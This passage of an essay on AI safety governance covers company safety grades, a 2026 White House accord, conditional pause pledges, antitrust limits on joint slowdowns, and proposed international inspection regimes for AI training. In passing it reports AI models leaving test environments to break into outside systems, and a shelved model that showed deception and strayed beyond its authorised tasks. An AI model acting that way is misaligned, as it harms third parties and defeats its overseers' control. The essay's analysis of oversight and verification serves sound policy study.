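| Mistral | Did not sign | Not graded | F | No |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's average was 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3, so it lost the grade by 0.02 points. The last column matters more, because the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places and the four that didn't came last. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering may also have raised their grades, because reviewers can't credit precautions they don't know about.

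The reviewers were also not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Their grades for existential safety, where no company scored above a D+, depend a good deal on how dangerous they expect AI to become, and someone who thinks the danger is remote would grade more generously.

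Other findings depend less on that judgement because they concern who holds power inside a company, which bears directly on whether it would keep a costly promise. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute found it unclear who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, could stop a release.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump obtained new promises from six companies in the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The document describes four layers of controls and audits. In the first, the company monitors its models in training and in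 use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor check these controls, and everyone involved reports to an independent committee of the board.

The concern about hacking came after Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

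The layers of oversight are meant to catch what people closer to the work miss or prefer to ignore. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models began hacking outside systems. A board committee would have let the people who raised those warnings take them above the executives, though it might still have sided with the executives.

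Connor Martin used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US government's committee on foreign investment. By law those agreements had to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he finds that the accord meets none of these conditions. Its key sentence begins "we believe each company should implement", and a company can't break a statement of belief. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly and set standards. Martin also considers the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

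Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step", and there is a reasonable case for that view. The 2023 commitments didn't specify who inside a company should be responsible for safety. This accord assigns that responsibility to a board committee, and directors have legal duties that a press release does not create. Six companies can also adopt four general layers at once and work out the details as they learn, which is harder once a statute sets them.

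Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. For example, a company could hire an auditor to examine its public chatbot but leave out the stronger models that only its staff use. It would then have all four layers but little protection where the danger was greatest. The reports also go to the company's own board, so outsiders would learn the auditor's findings only if the company chose to share them.

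What happened in 2023 supports the critics. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and let the public check the results. The accord is vaguer than the document they criticised and does not provide for public reports. Its best feature is the outside auditor, but companies need a reason to hire a strict one.

Two of the signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start", according to Basu and to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The government has since taken a small step towards doing its own checks. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports the creation of a group of senior officials under the Director of National Intelligence.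 At its first meeting, the group commissioned a report on AI risk and told a defence official, Emil Michael, to set up a system for reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

### When companies held back

OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

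OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* had learned of more deception and of trouble keeping the model within its authorised tasks. This is the best single piece of evidence that a company's own standards can bind it, because the model was finished and ready to earn money, and competitors were selling theirs. The cost was limited, though, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

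Both companies also give outside evaluators access. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announces similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

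An embedded evaluator can see what a visiting auditor would miss, such as a test that staff dropped because it was slowing a release. METR has shown that it will publish unwelcome conclusions. In November it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI research was speeding up. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may well be a good reason, but it means that readers have to trust METR's summary.

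This is more openness than the nuclear operators' institute offers, but a bad report from METR carries no financial penalty. The companies also chose their evaluators, and no law requires them to continue the arrangement.

### Pledges to pause

AI companies have retreated most clearly from their promises about future conduct. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to stop training or releasing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026, a new version dropped the promise to do this alone. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the safety index, said in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) that Anthropic would now consider such a pause only if its competitors did the same. OpenAI attached similar conditions to its own pledge, while Google DeepMind and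 Meta "voided those commitments entirely".

Anthropic explained the change by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said that tests had turned out to be too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and it doubted that any company could build the strongest safeguards without their help. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

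The first reason is serious because, if one reckless developer could cause the whole harm, a pause by another company achieves little and may give the reckless one the lead. But every company can say the same about its rivals, and if they all do, nobody pauses. A conditional promise could solve this if each company said exactly what would make it stop and somebody could confirm that the others had stopped too. Krishan found that the companies' public calls for a joint pause met neither condition, with no defined trigger and nobody to judge whether one had been reached.

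The change also seems to conflict with an earlier commitment. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and 12 other companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. They did not make this promise conditional on what their rivals did.

It may seem strange that OpenAI could halt its most important work for 11 days while no leading company would promise to halt for as long as safety required. The incentives are quite different. Suppose that a two-week pause costs a company $400 million and lowers the chance of another break-in from 30% to 5%. If a break-in would cost the company $2 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, the pause saves it $500 million and pays for itself. (OpenAI does face a class action over the Hugging Face breach, as Duball reports.)

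Suppose a one-year pause costs a $1 trillion company $10 billion and lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. Even if the catastrophe would wipe out the company, the pause is worth only $9 billion to its shareholders, which is less than it costs. If the catastrophe would also do $100 trillion of damage to everyone else, the pause is worth another $900 billion to them. The pause is worth even less to shareholders if a rival could cause the same catastrophe in the meantime.

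Investors add to the pressure. Martin observes in his commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations that a company has a business reason to shift money and computing power from capability to safety only if it would earn no less by doing so. Anthropic, which had an operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, needs its next model to sell, even if its leaders are sincere about safety.

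AI companies have been most willing to hold back after a visible failure that could hurt them directly, and least willing to bind themselves against a larger danger that would fall mostly on other people. The pattern is similar in the chemical industry, where firms that joined the code probably had fewer explosions but didn't cut their pollution.

### Why slowing down together may be illegal

If no AI company can stop alone without falling behind its competitors, the companies could agree to stop together. In the United States, this creates a legal problem because antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell. Four carmakers that agreed to delay a better engine would be running a cartel, and a court might take much the same view of four AI companies that agreed to delay a better model.

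On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting the idea (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers argue that customers pay the same subscription price and wait longer for a better product.

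The subscribers have to prove that an agreement existed. Companies may lawfully do the same thing at the same time if each decides for itself, and saying that a slowdown would be wise is not a contract. If there was an agreement, good intentions might not make it lawful. A society of engineers banned competitive bidding in its ethics code and defended the ban by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry couldn't excuse itself by arguing that competition was dangerous.

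Sacks advised the labs that they need nobody's permission to slow down. Each lab may do so alone, although competition discourages it. If the labs promise one another to slow down, they take a legal risk, and the accord's commitment to regular meetings doesn't remove it. Martin thinks Trump's signature could be read as a hint that federal officials wouldn't take action. Private customers can still sue, and if they win they can collect three times their losses.

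Much useful cooperation between AI companies carries little antitrust risk. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and the same reasoning would apply to sharing a method for keeping a model inside its test environment. The risk grows as companies move from discussing how to test a model to discussing when to release it. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since an exemption written for safety could also protect an agreement to keep out smaller competitors. A law that required a delay would avoid this problem,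 because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

Even a lawful pact among the American leaders would leave out many developers of **open-weight models**, which anyone can download and change. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai release such models, and none signed either set of White House commitments. Mistral and Z.ai signed at Seoul, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, so no single association or pledge covers all four. Pauses and embedded evaluators also do less once people have downloaded a model. Mistral told Axios that the safety index penalises openness, that businesses can add the controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. Open models do benefit from outside scrutiny, but outsiders who find a flaw can't remove it from the copies people have downloaded. The index doesn't show that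 openness alone explains poor grades, since xAI keeps its main models closed and scored about as badly as DeepSeek.

### How to tell whether a pledge changes behaviour

Scores from a single date don't show whether companies changed because of a pledge or signed it because they already behaved well. Researchers could instead measure the same practices before and after the pledge, both in companies that signed and in similar ones that didn't. Suppose that over two years the share of signatories using outside red-teamers rises from 40% to 80%, while the share among the other companies rises from 20% to 55%. Signatories gained 40 points and the others 35, so the pledge probably added about five. The White House commitments suit this method quite well because companies signed on three different dates. If the promises mattered, each group's practices should have improved soon after it signed. As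 with treaties, the comparison would understate the effect if the pledge also influenced companies that never signed.

The most informative cases are those in which keeping a safety promise conflicts with making a profit. OpenAI's shelved model is one, but the public learned of it through a newspaper and a few remarks by the company. To create a better record, a company would write down before training which test results would make it delay a release. An embedded evaluator could then report every case in which a model failed and what the company did about it. A record of ten such conflicts, with the promise kept in nine, would be far more useful than a letter grade. It would matter whether the company held back while a rival was launching a stronger model, because Anthropic's argument against pausing alone applies in that situation.

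Accident counts would also help if they were reported with the number of tests run. Four disclosed break-ins in 10,000 test runs may reflect better safety than one in 500, and a company that discloses none may not be looking for them. The incident-reporting system that the Super Intelligence Force has ordered could supply these figures if it required every developer to report both accidents and test runs.

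By the accord's first anniversary, it will be fairly easy to check whether each signatory has complied by naming an outside auditor and publishing what the auditor may examine. Learning whether the audits make anyone safer will be harder. Six companies are too few for a statistical comparison, but they train and test many models, so an outside body could randomly choose some to recheck without warning, much as researchers in Gujarat arranged second readings of factory pollution. If the results of the surprise checks kept differing from the companies' own reports, the audits would not be working.

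## Whether an international agreement on AI could be reached and checked

Surprise checks could show whether the six companies in the White House accord are keeping their promises, but all six are American. If they slowed down, their closest rivals would be in China, where an American auditor has no right to inspect. A limit that held in both countries would require an agreement between the two governments, and each would want proof that the other was complying.

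### Three designs

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments would first make their own developers report large training runs, submit to outside tests and open their data centres to auditors. An International AI Agency would then check that each government was applying common safeguards. A second treaty would bar countries that the agency had not certified from importing the most advanced chips. Belfield would start with joint tests by existing government AI institutes and trial inspections of data centres, and he expects the whole system to take years or decades.

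In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose relying more on trade. Their proposed organisation would certify countries and leave national regulators to deal with companies, so foreign officials would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. To discourage free riding, enforcement would be a condition of certification, so a government that kept trading with an offender could lose its own certificate.

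Aviation already works a little like this. In 2021 the American aviation regulator decided that its Mexican counterpart fell short of international safety standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until Mexico fixed the problems two years later. Such a rule would be harder to enforce for AI, because officials can easily tell which country an airline comes from but can't tell from a car which AI model helped to design its brakes.

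The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. It fears that superintelligence would kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared sites.

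| | Inspection agency | Certification of countries | Halt on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Governments, which then regulate their developers | Governments, for civilian AI only | Governments, and through them companies and researchers |
| What inspectors check | National safeguards, large training runs, data centres | National regulators' rules and how they apply them | Chips, chip factories, data centres, training code and data, research |
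| What follows a breach | No imports of advanced chips | Loss of trade in AI products, and possibly of chips | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |

Withholding chips or trade works best against countries that depend on others for them. The United States designs most of the best AI chips, so it would be hard to cut off, and China is building up its own supply. The agency and the certification scheme are therefore weakest against these two countries, which matter most.

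MIRI's draft deals with this by putting those two countries in charge, as the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Either could therefore block a surprise inspection of its own sites, though each would still have its intelligence services. If other measures failed or there was no time for them, the draft would let a member attack a data centre where it had credible evidence of a forbidden project. Members would promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after a rival bombed a site on its territory.

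Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and create powers that governments could abuse. They think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these drawbacks. They also estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would hold for perhaps a couple of years. If they are right, an agreement between the two countries could start a halt but could not sustain it without enforcement in other countries.

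### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would begin by counting chips. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips, so inspectors could record each new chip's serial number and follow it from buyer to buyer. They would have to trace chips already in use through sales records, customs data and interviews. Even small gaps in the count would matter. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a country owned a million H100s and inspectors found 99% of them, the missing 10,000 could together reach MIRI's limit in 28 hours. In about four months, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's threshold.

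The next step is to find the data centres. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a site with 100,000 chips uses 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can detect the buildings and the heat, and utilities know where the electricity goes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find.

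Checking what the chips compute is much harder, because neither companies nor armies will hand over their models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes how inspectors might do it without being able to copy anything. In one version, the developer declares each large computing job and submits a digital fingerprint of its code, data and intermediate results. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but it stops matching if anyone alters them. Inspectors then rerun randomly chosen parts of the job on a small computer that both sides trust. If 1% of the parts were false and inspectors reran 300 of them, they would have a 95% chance of checking at least one false part.

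Inspectors also need to know that the chips ran only the declared jobs. Power meters, or devices attached to the cables between chips, can measure roughly how much work the chips did, which inspectors can compare with the declared jobs. The measurements have to be very accurate, because 10,000 H100s running a secret job for 5% of one month would exceed MIRI's limit. Inspectors would also run agreed tests on the declared model, for example to measure how much it helps someone build a weapon.

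### How much of this is ready

Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually use six largely independent methods to check compliance with an international agreement on AI. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

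Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so governments could start them quickly. Their effectiveness is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal those people are. If spies, whistleblowers and interviews each had an independent 30% chance of exposing the project, there would be a 66% chance that at least one would succeed. But a small, carefully chosen team might evade all three.

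The technical methods for checking an agreement aren't ready to withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round them until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems, such as making tamper-proof enclosures and proving that a chip contains no hidden circuits. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and others that strong versions of features built into chips would take two to five years to develop, while weaker ones could be ready in months. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could fit such features to existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

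*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) seems more optimistic. It concludes that checking many agreements is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, but that most of the methods still need years of research and that governments would need strong political will and some help from the countries they monitored. The estimates are compatible because an early agreement could put inspectors inside data centres full-time and replace some of them with equipment later. This would make the agreement more intrusive at the start, when the parties trusted each other least.

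Money is a small part of the obstacle. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, cites an industry estimate that puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion. By comparison, the British government gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for its first two years.

### What would escape the inspectors

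A limit on computing gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite research that found developers needed about a third as much computing each year to reach the same level of ability. Today, 16 H100s would take two years to train a model using 10²⁴ operations. If that trend continued for four years, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in nine days, in a cluster too small for the treaty to cover. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the computing needed by as much as roughly two years of typical progress.

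This is why MIRI's draft would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers and track their jobs. That might work for the roughly 5,000 technical staff whom Scher and colleagues count at the top companies, but they concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue an entirely different approach. AI systems also do a growing share of the research, so inspectors would learn less by watching the people. Belfield's plan has a similar weakness. He assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computing, and says the case for his institutions would be much weaker if it didn't.

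Copying an existing model is another way to evade an agreement. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive. A thief would need far fewer chips to run the model than it took to train it. In 2024 Belfield reported that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, the level needed to reliably stop criminal gangs or a company's own staff from stealing a model. Developers also release many models deliberately. Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the limit in MIRI's draft in mid-2025. The draft would let people continue to use them but would restrict further training.

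A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called **distillation**. The new model gains some of the ability produced by the stronger model's larger training run, perhaps without crossing any limit itself. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chip inspectors would struggle to detect distillation. The company that sells access to the stronger model has a better chance, because it can look for groups of accounts that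 ask questions systematically.

These gaps do less damage to an agreement meant to slow the leaders than to one that must stop everyone for decades. A country that relies on distillation or stolen models needs someone else to train a stronger model first, so if the leaders stopped, it would have nothing newer to copy. Better algorithms don't have this limitation, which makes them the most serious threat to a long halt.

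Even perfect inspections would not make anyone safer if the rules being checked were ineffective. Baker and colleagues point out that it takes separate research to show that a technical rule, such as a cap on operations or a maximum score on a test, reduces the danger it is meant to address.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The comparison holds best for the physical side of AI. Training frontier AI models and making nuclear bombs both require scarce inputs and large facilities, and both use equipment that can serve peaceful or dangerous purposes. Governments can therefore offer a bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries that accept inspection get help with peaceful uses.

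The comparison with nuclear material holds less well for accounting. A plant that loses plutonium to theft has less than its records show, but a company whose model has been copied still has the original. Inspectors also know roughly how much plutonium it takes to make a bomb, while nobody knows how many computing operations it takes to make a dangerous AI. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, that kind of uncertainty about a threshold made cooperation collapse.

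The economics also differ from those of nuclear arms control. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons could still build nuclear power stations, and few private companies had hoped to sell the weapons. AI is a general-purpose technology that private companies develop and more than a billion people use, so limiting the strongest models would affect a country's businesses as well as its armed forces.

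A single failure could also matter more with AI than with nuclear weapons. The nuclear treaty has survived even though four countries outside it now have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues consider one superintelligence as dangerous as a full nuclear war, so an AI treaty with the same record would have failed by their standard. People who expect AI to be dangerous in more gradual ways could accept a few violations.

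Hatz thinks the comparison is valuable partly because such differences show which nuclear policies would not work for AI. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the 1946 American plan for atomic energy failed because the Soviet Union suspected it would lock in American dominance. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. China would see an AI treaty that froze the present order much as Stalin saw the 1946 plan. An agreement may have to wait until the American and Chinese governments both believe that they could lose the race, or that everyone could lose.

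Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the two countries might restrain each other without a treaty, through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's data centres if it sought dominance through superintelligence. But a government can only deter a project it can detect, so it would face many of the same problems as inspectors, and it would have no right to enter the data centres.

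### Many declarations and few obligations

No international agreement in force limits how powerful an AI model anyone may train. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the countries that ratify it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither can give orders. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the panel gives every country the same evidence and that all of them have a voice in the Dialogue. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wants governments to use both bodies to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate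 and verify the risks.

The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that the framework António Guterres requested could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Guterres wants a legally binding treaty for autonomous weapons, but the term "framework" leaves open whether this agreement would bind anyone. He leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the one-year deadline.

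On 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI. France did not sign (Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*), but seven weeks later President Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway (Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*). Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

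The signatories of the Paris Call promised ways to shut models down, alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the text as too weak. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Still, companies and governments rarely sign the same promises, and alerts about incidents would be useful even among a small group.

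Britain hopes to bring in the larger powers through the G20. After the Paris meeting it wanted to take international AI norms to the group, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), and on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, but the group decides by consensus, so Burnham may be unable to get a strong text that both will sign. G20 declarations are also not legally binding.

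In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter commits nobody to anything, but its signatories could help design the checks, and an inspectorate would depend on staff like them to report violations.

### What the United States and China want

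Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this position to self-interest, since the country has the leading companies and can regulate them at home if it wants to. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

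China has been friendlier to international bodies and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. But supporting an organisation is much easier than admitting inspectors. Wilkinson and colleagues believe that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are designed to avoid giving that access, so better technology might weaken this objection, though it would do little about the American one.

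In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that rivalry between the United States and China had stalled discussions on global AI governance. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents (Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. Like the Cold War hotline, it sets no limits itself but could make later agreements easier.

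### Whether it takes a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. A crisis attracts attention, shortens the time for decisions and weakens the people who usually block them. Their examples include the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017. They don't want a crisis, and they warn that the opportunity it creates is brief.

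The cases show that crises can help governments reach agreements, but not that crises are necessary. Testing that would also require counting the crises that led to no agreement and the agreements reached without a crisis. For example, governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. However, they gave up little by accepting that ban, and they would give up a lot by limiting frontier AI.

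The crises also produced modest results. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments adopted one convention on warning other countries of an accident and another on helping them. A broader convention on nuclear safety followed only in 1994, and its members review one another's reports but impose no penalties. The financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board and new international standards for banks, but neither is based on a treaty, and each country has to write the standards into its own law. After Covid-19, governments took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they postponed the rules on sharing samples of dangerous germs.

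The Hugging Face breach was a small test of the theory. In the five months or so after it, governments and companies produced the White House accord, the US–China dialogue and the Paris Call. The breach was not the only cause, but these events fit a pattern in which an alarming incident is followed by many declarations and no binding limit. A worse incident might lead to stronger commitments, but it could also make each government more determined to win the race, especially if that government blamed the other.

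Waiting for a crisis is risky because the crisis might be the disaster itself. Acting early would also make inspection less intrusive, according to MIRI's draft. Inspectors only need to watch training until someone has trained a dangerous model, but after that they would have to watch every large computer that could run it. Scher and colleagues say the same applies to AI that can do much of the work of AI research, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up that research considerably.

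Both sides can agree on preparation. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties in advance, decide which risks are unacceptable, give their AI institutes formal emergency powers and build the technical means to shut models down. If reliable checks take three years to develop and a crisis comes in two, a government that starts now will have them one year after the crisis, while one that waits for the crisis will have them three years after it. But Chatham House would put off the difficult questions of enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty until governments approve the treaty. Earlier plans failed over those questions, and governments would have to settle them in the middle of an emergency.

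### What would settle the question

Experiments could settle much of the technical disagreement. One team would hide a forbidden training run in a working data centre, and inspectors would try to find it without seeing the owner's secrets. After 20 such trials, with different ways of cheating, governments would know far more about how well inspection works. If inspectors caught 18 of the runs, the main remaining worry would be undeclared sites. If they caught five, a treaty would depend on spies and whistleblowers, and neither country would probably risk its lead on that. Researchers also need to keep measuring how fast algorithms improve, because that determines how long any limit on computing would stay useful.

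If China or the United States offered to give something up, that would be evidence that it wants an agreement, which experiments can't show. China could let foreign equipment into one of its large data centres, for example, or the United States could offer to limit its own companies if China accepted the same limit. The two governments would also have to agree on what to forbid, which may be easier for something narrow, such as AI that improves itself without human approval, than for superintelligence in general.

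Testing the checks first has a good precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not take effect until 1990, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. The equivalent for AI would be for each country to hide a training run in one of its data centres and let visiting inspectors try to find it.
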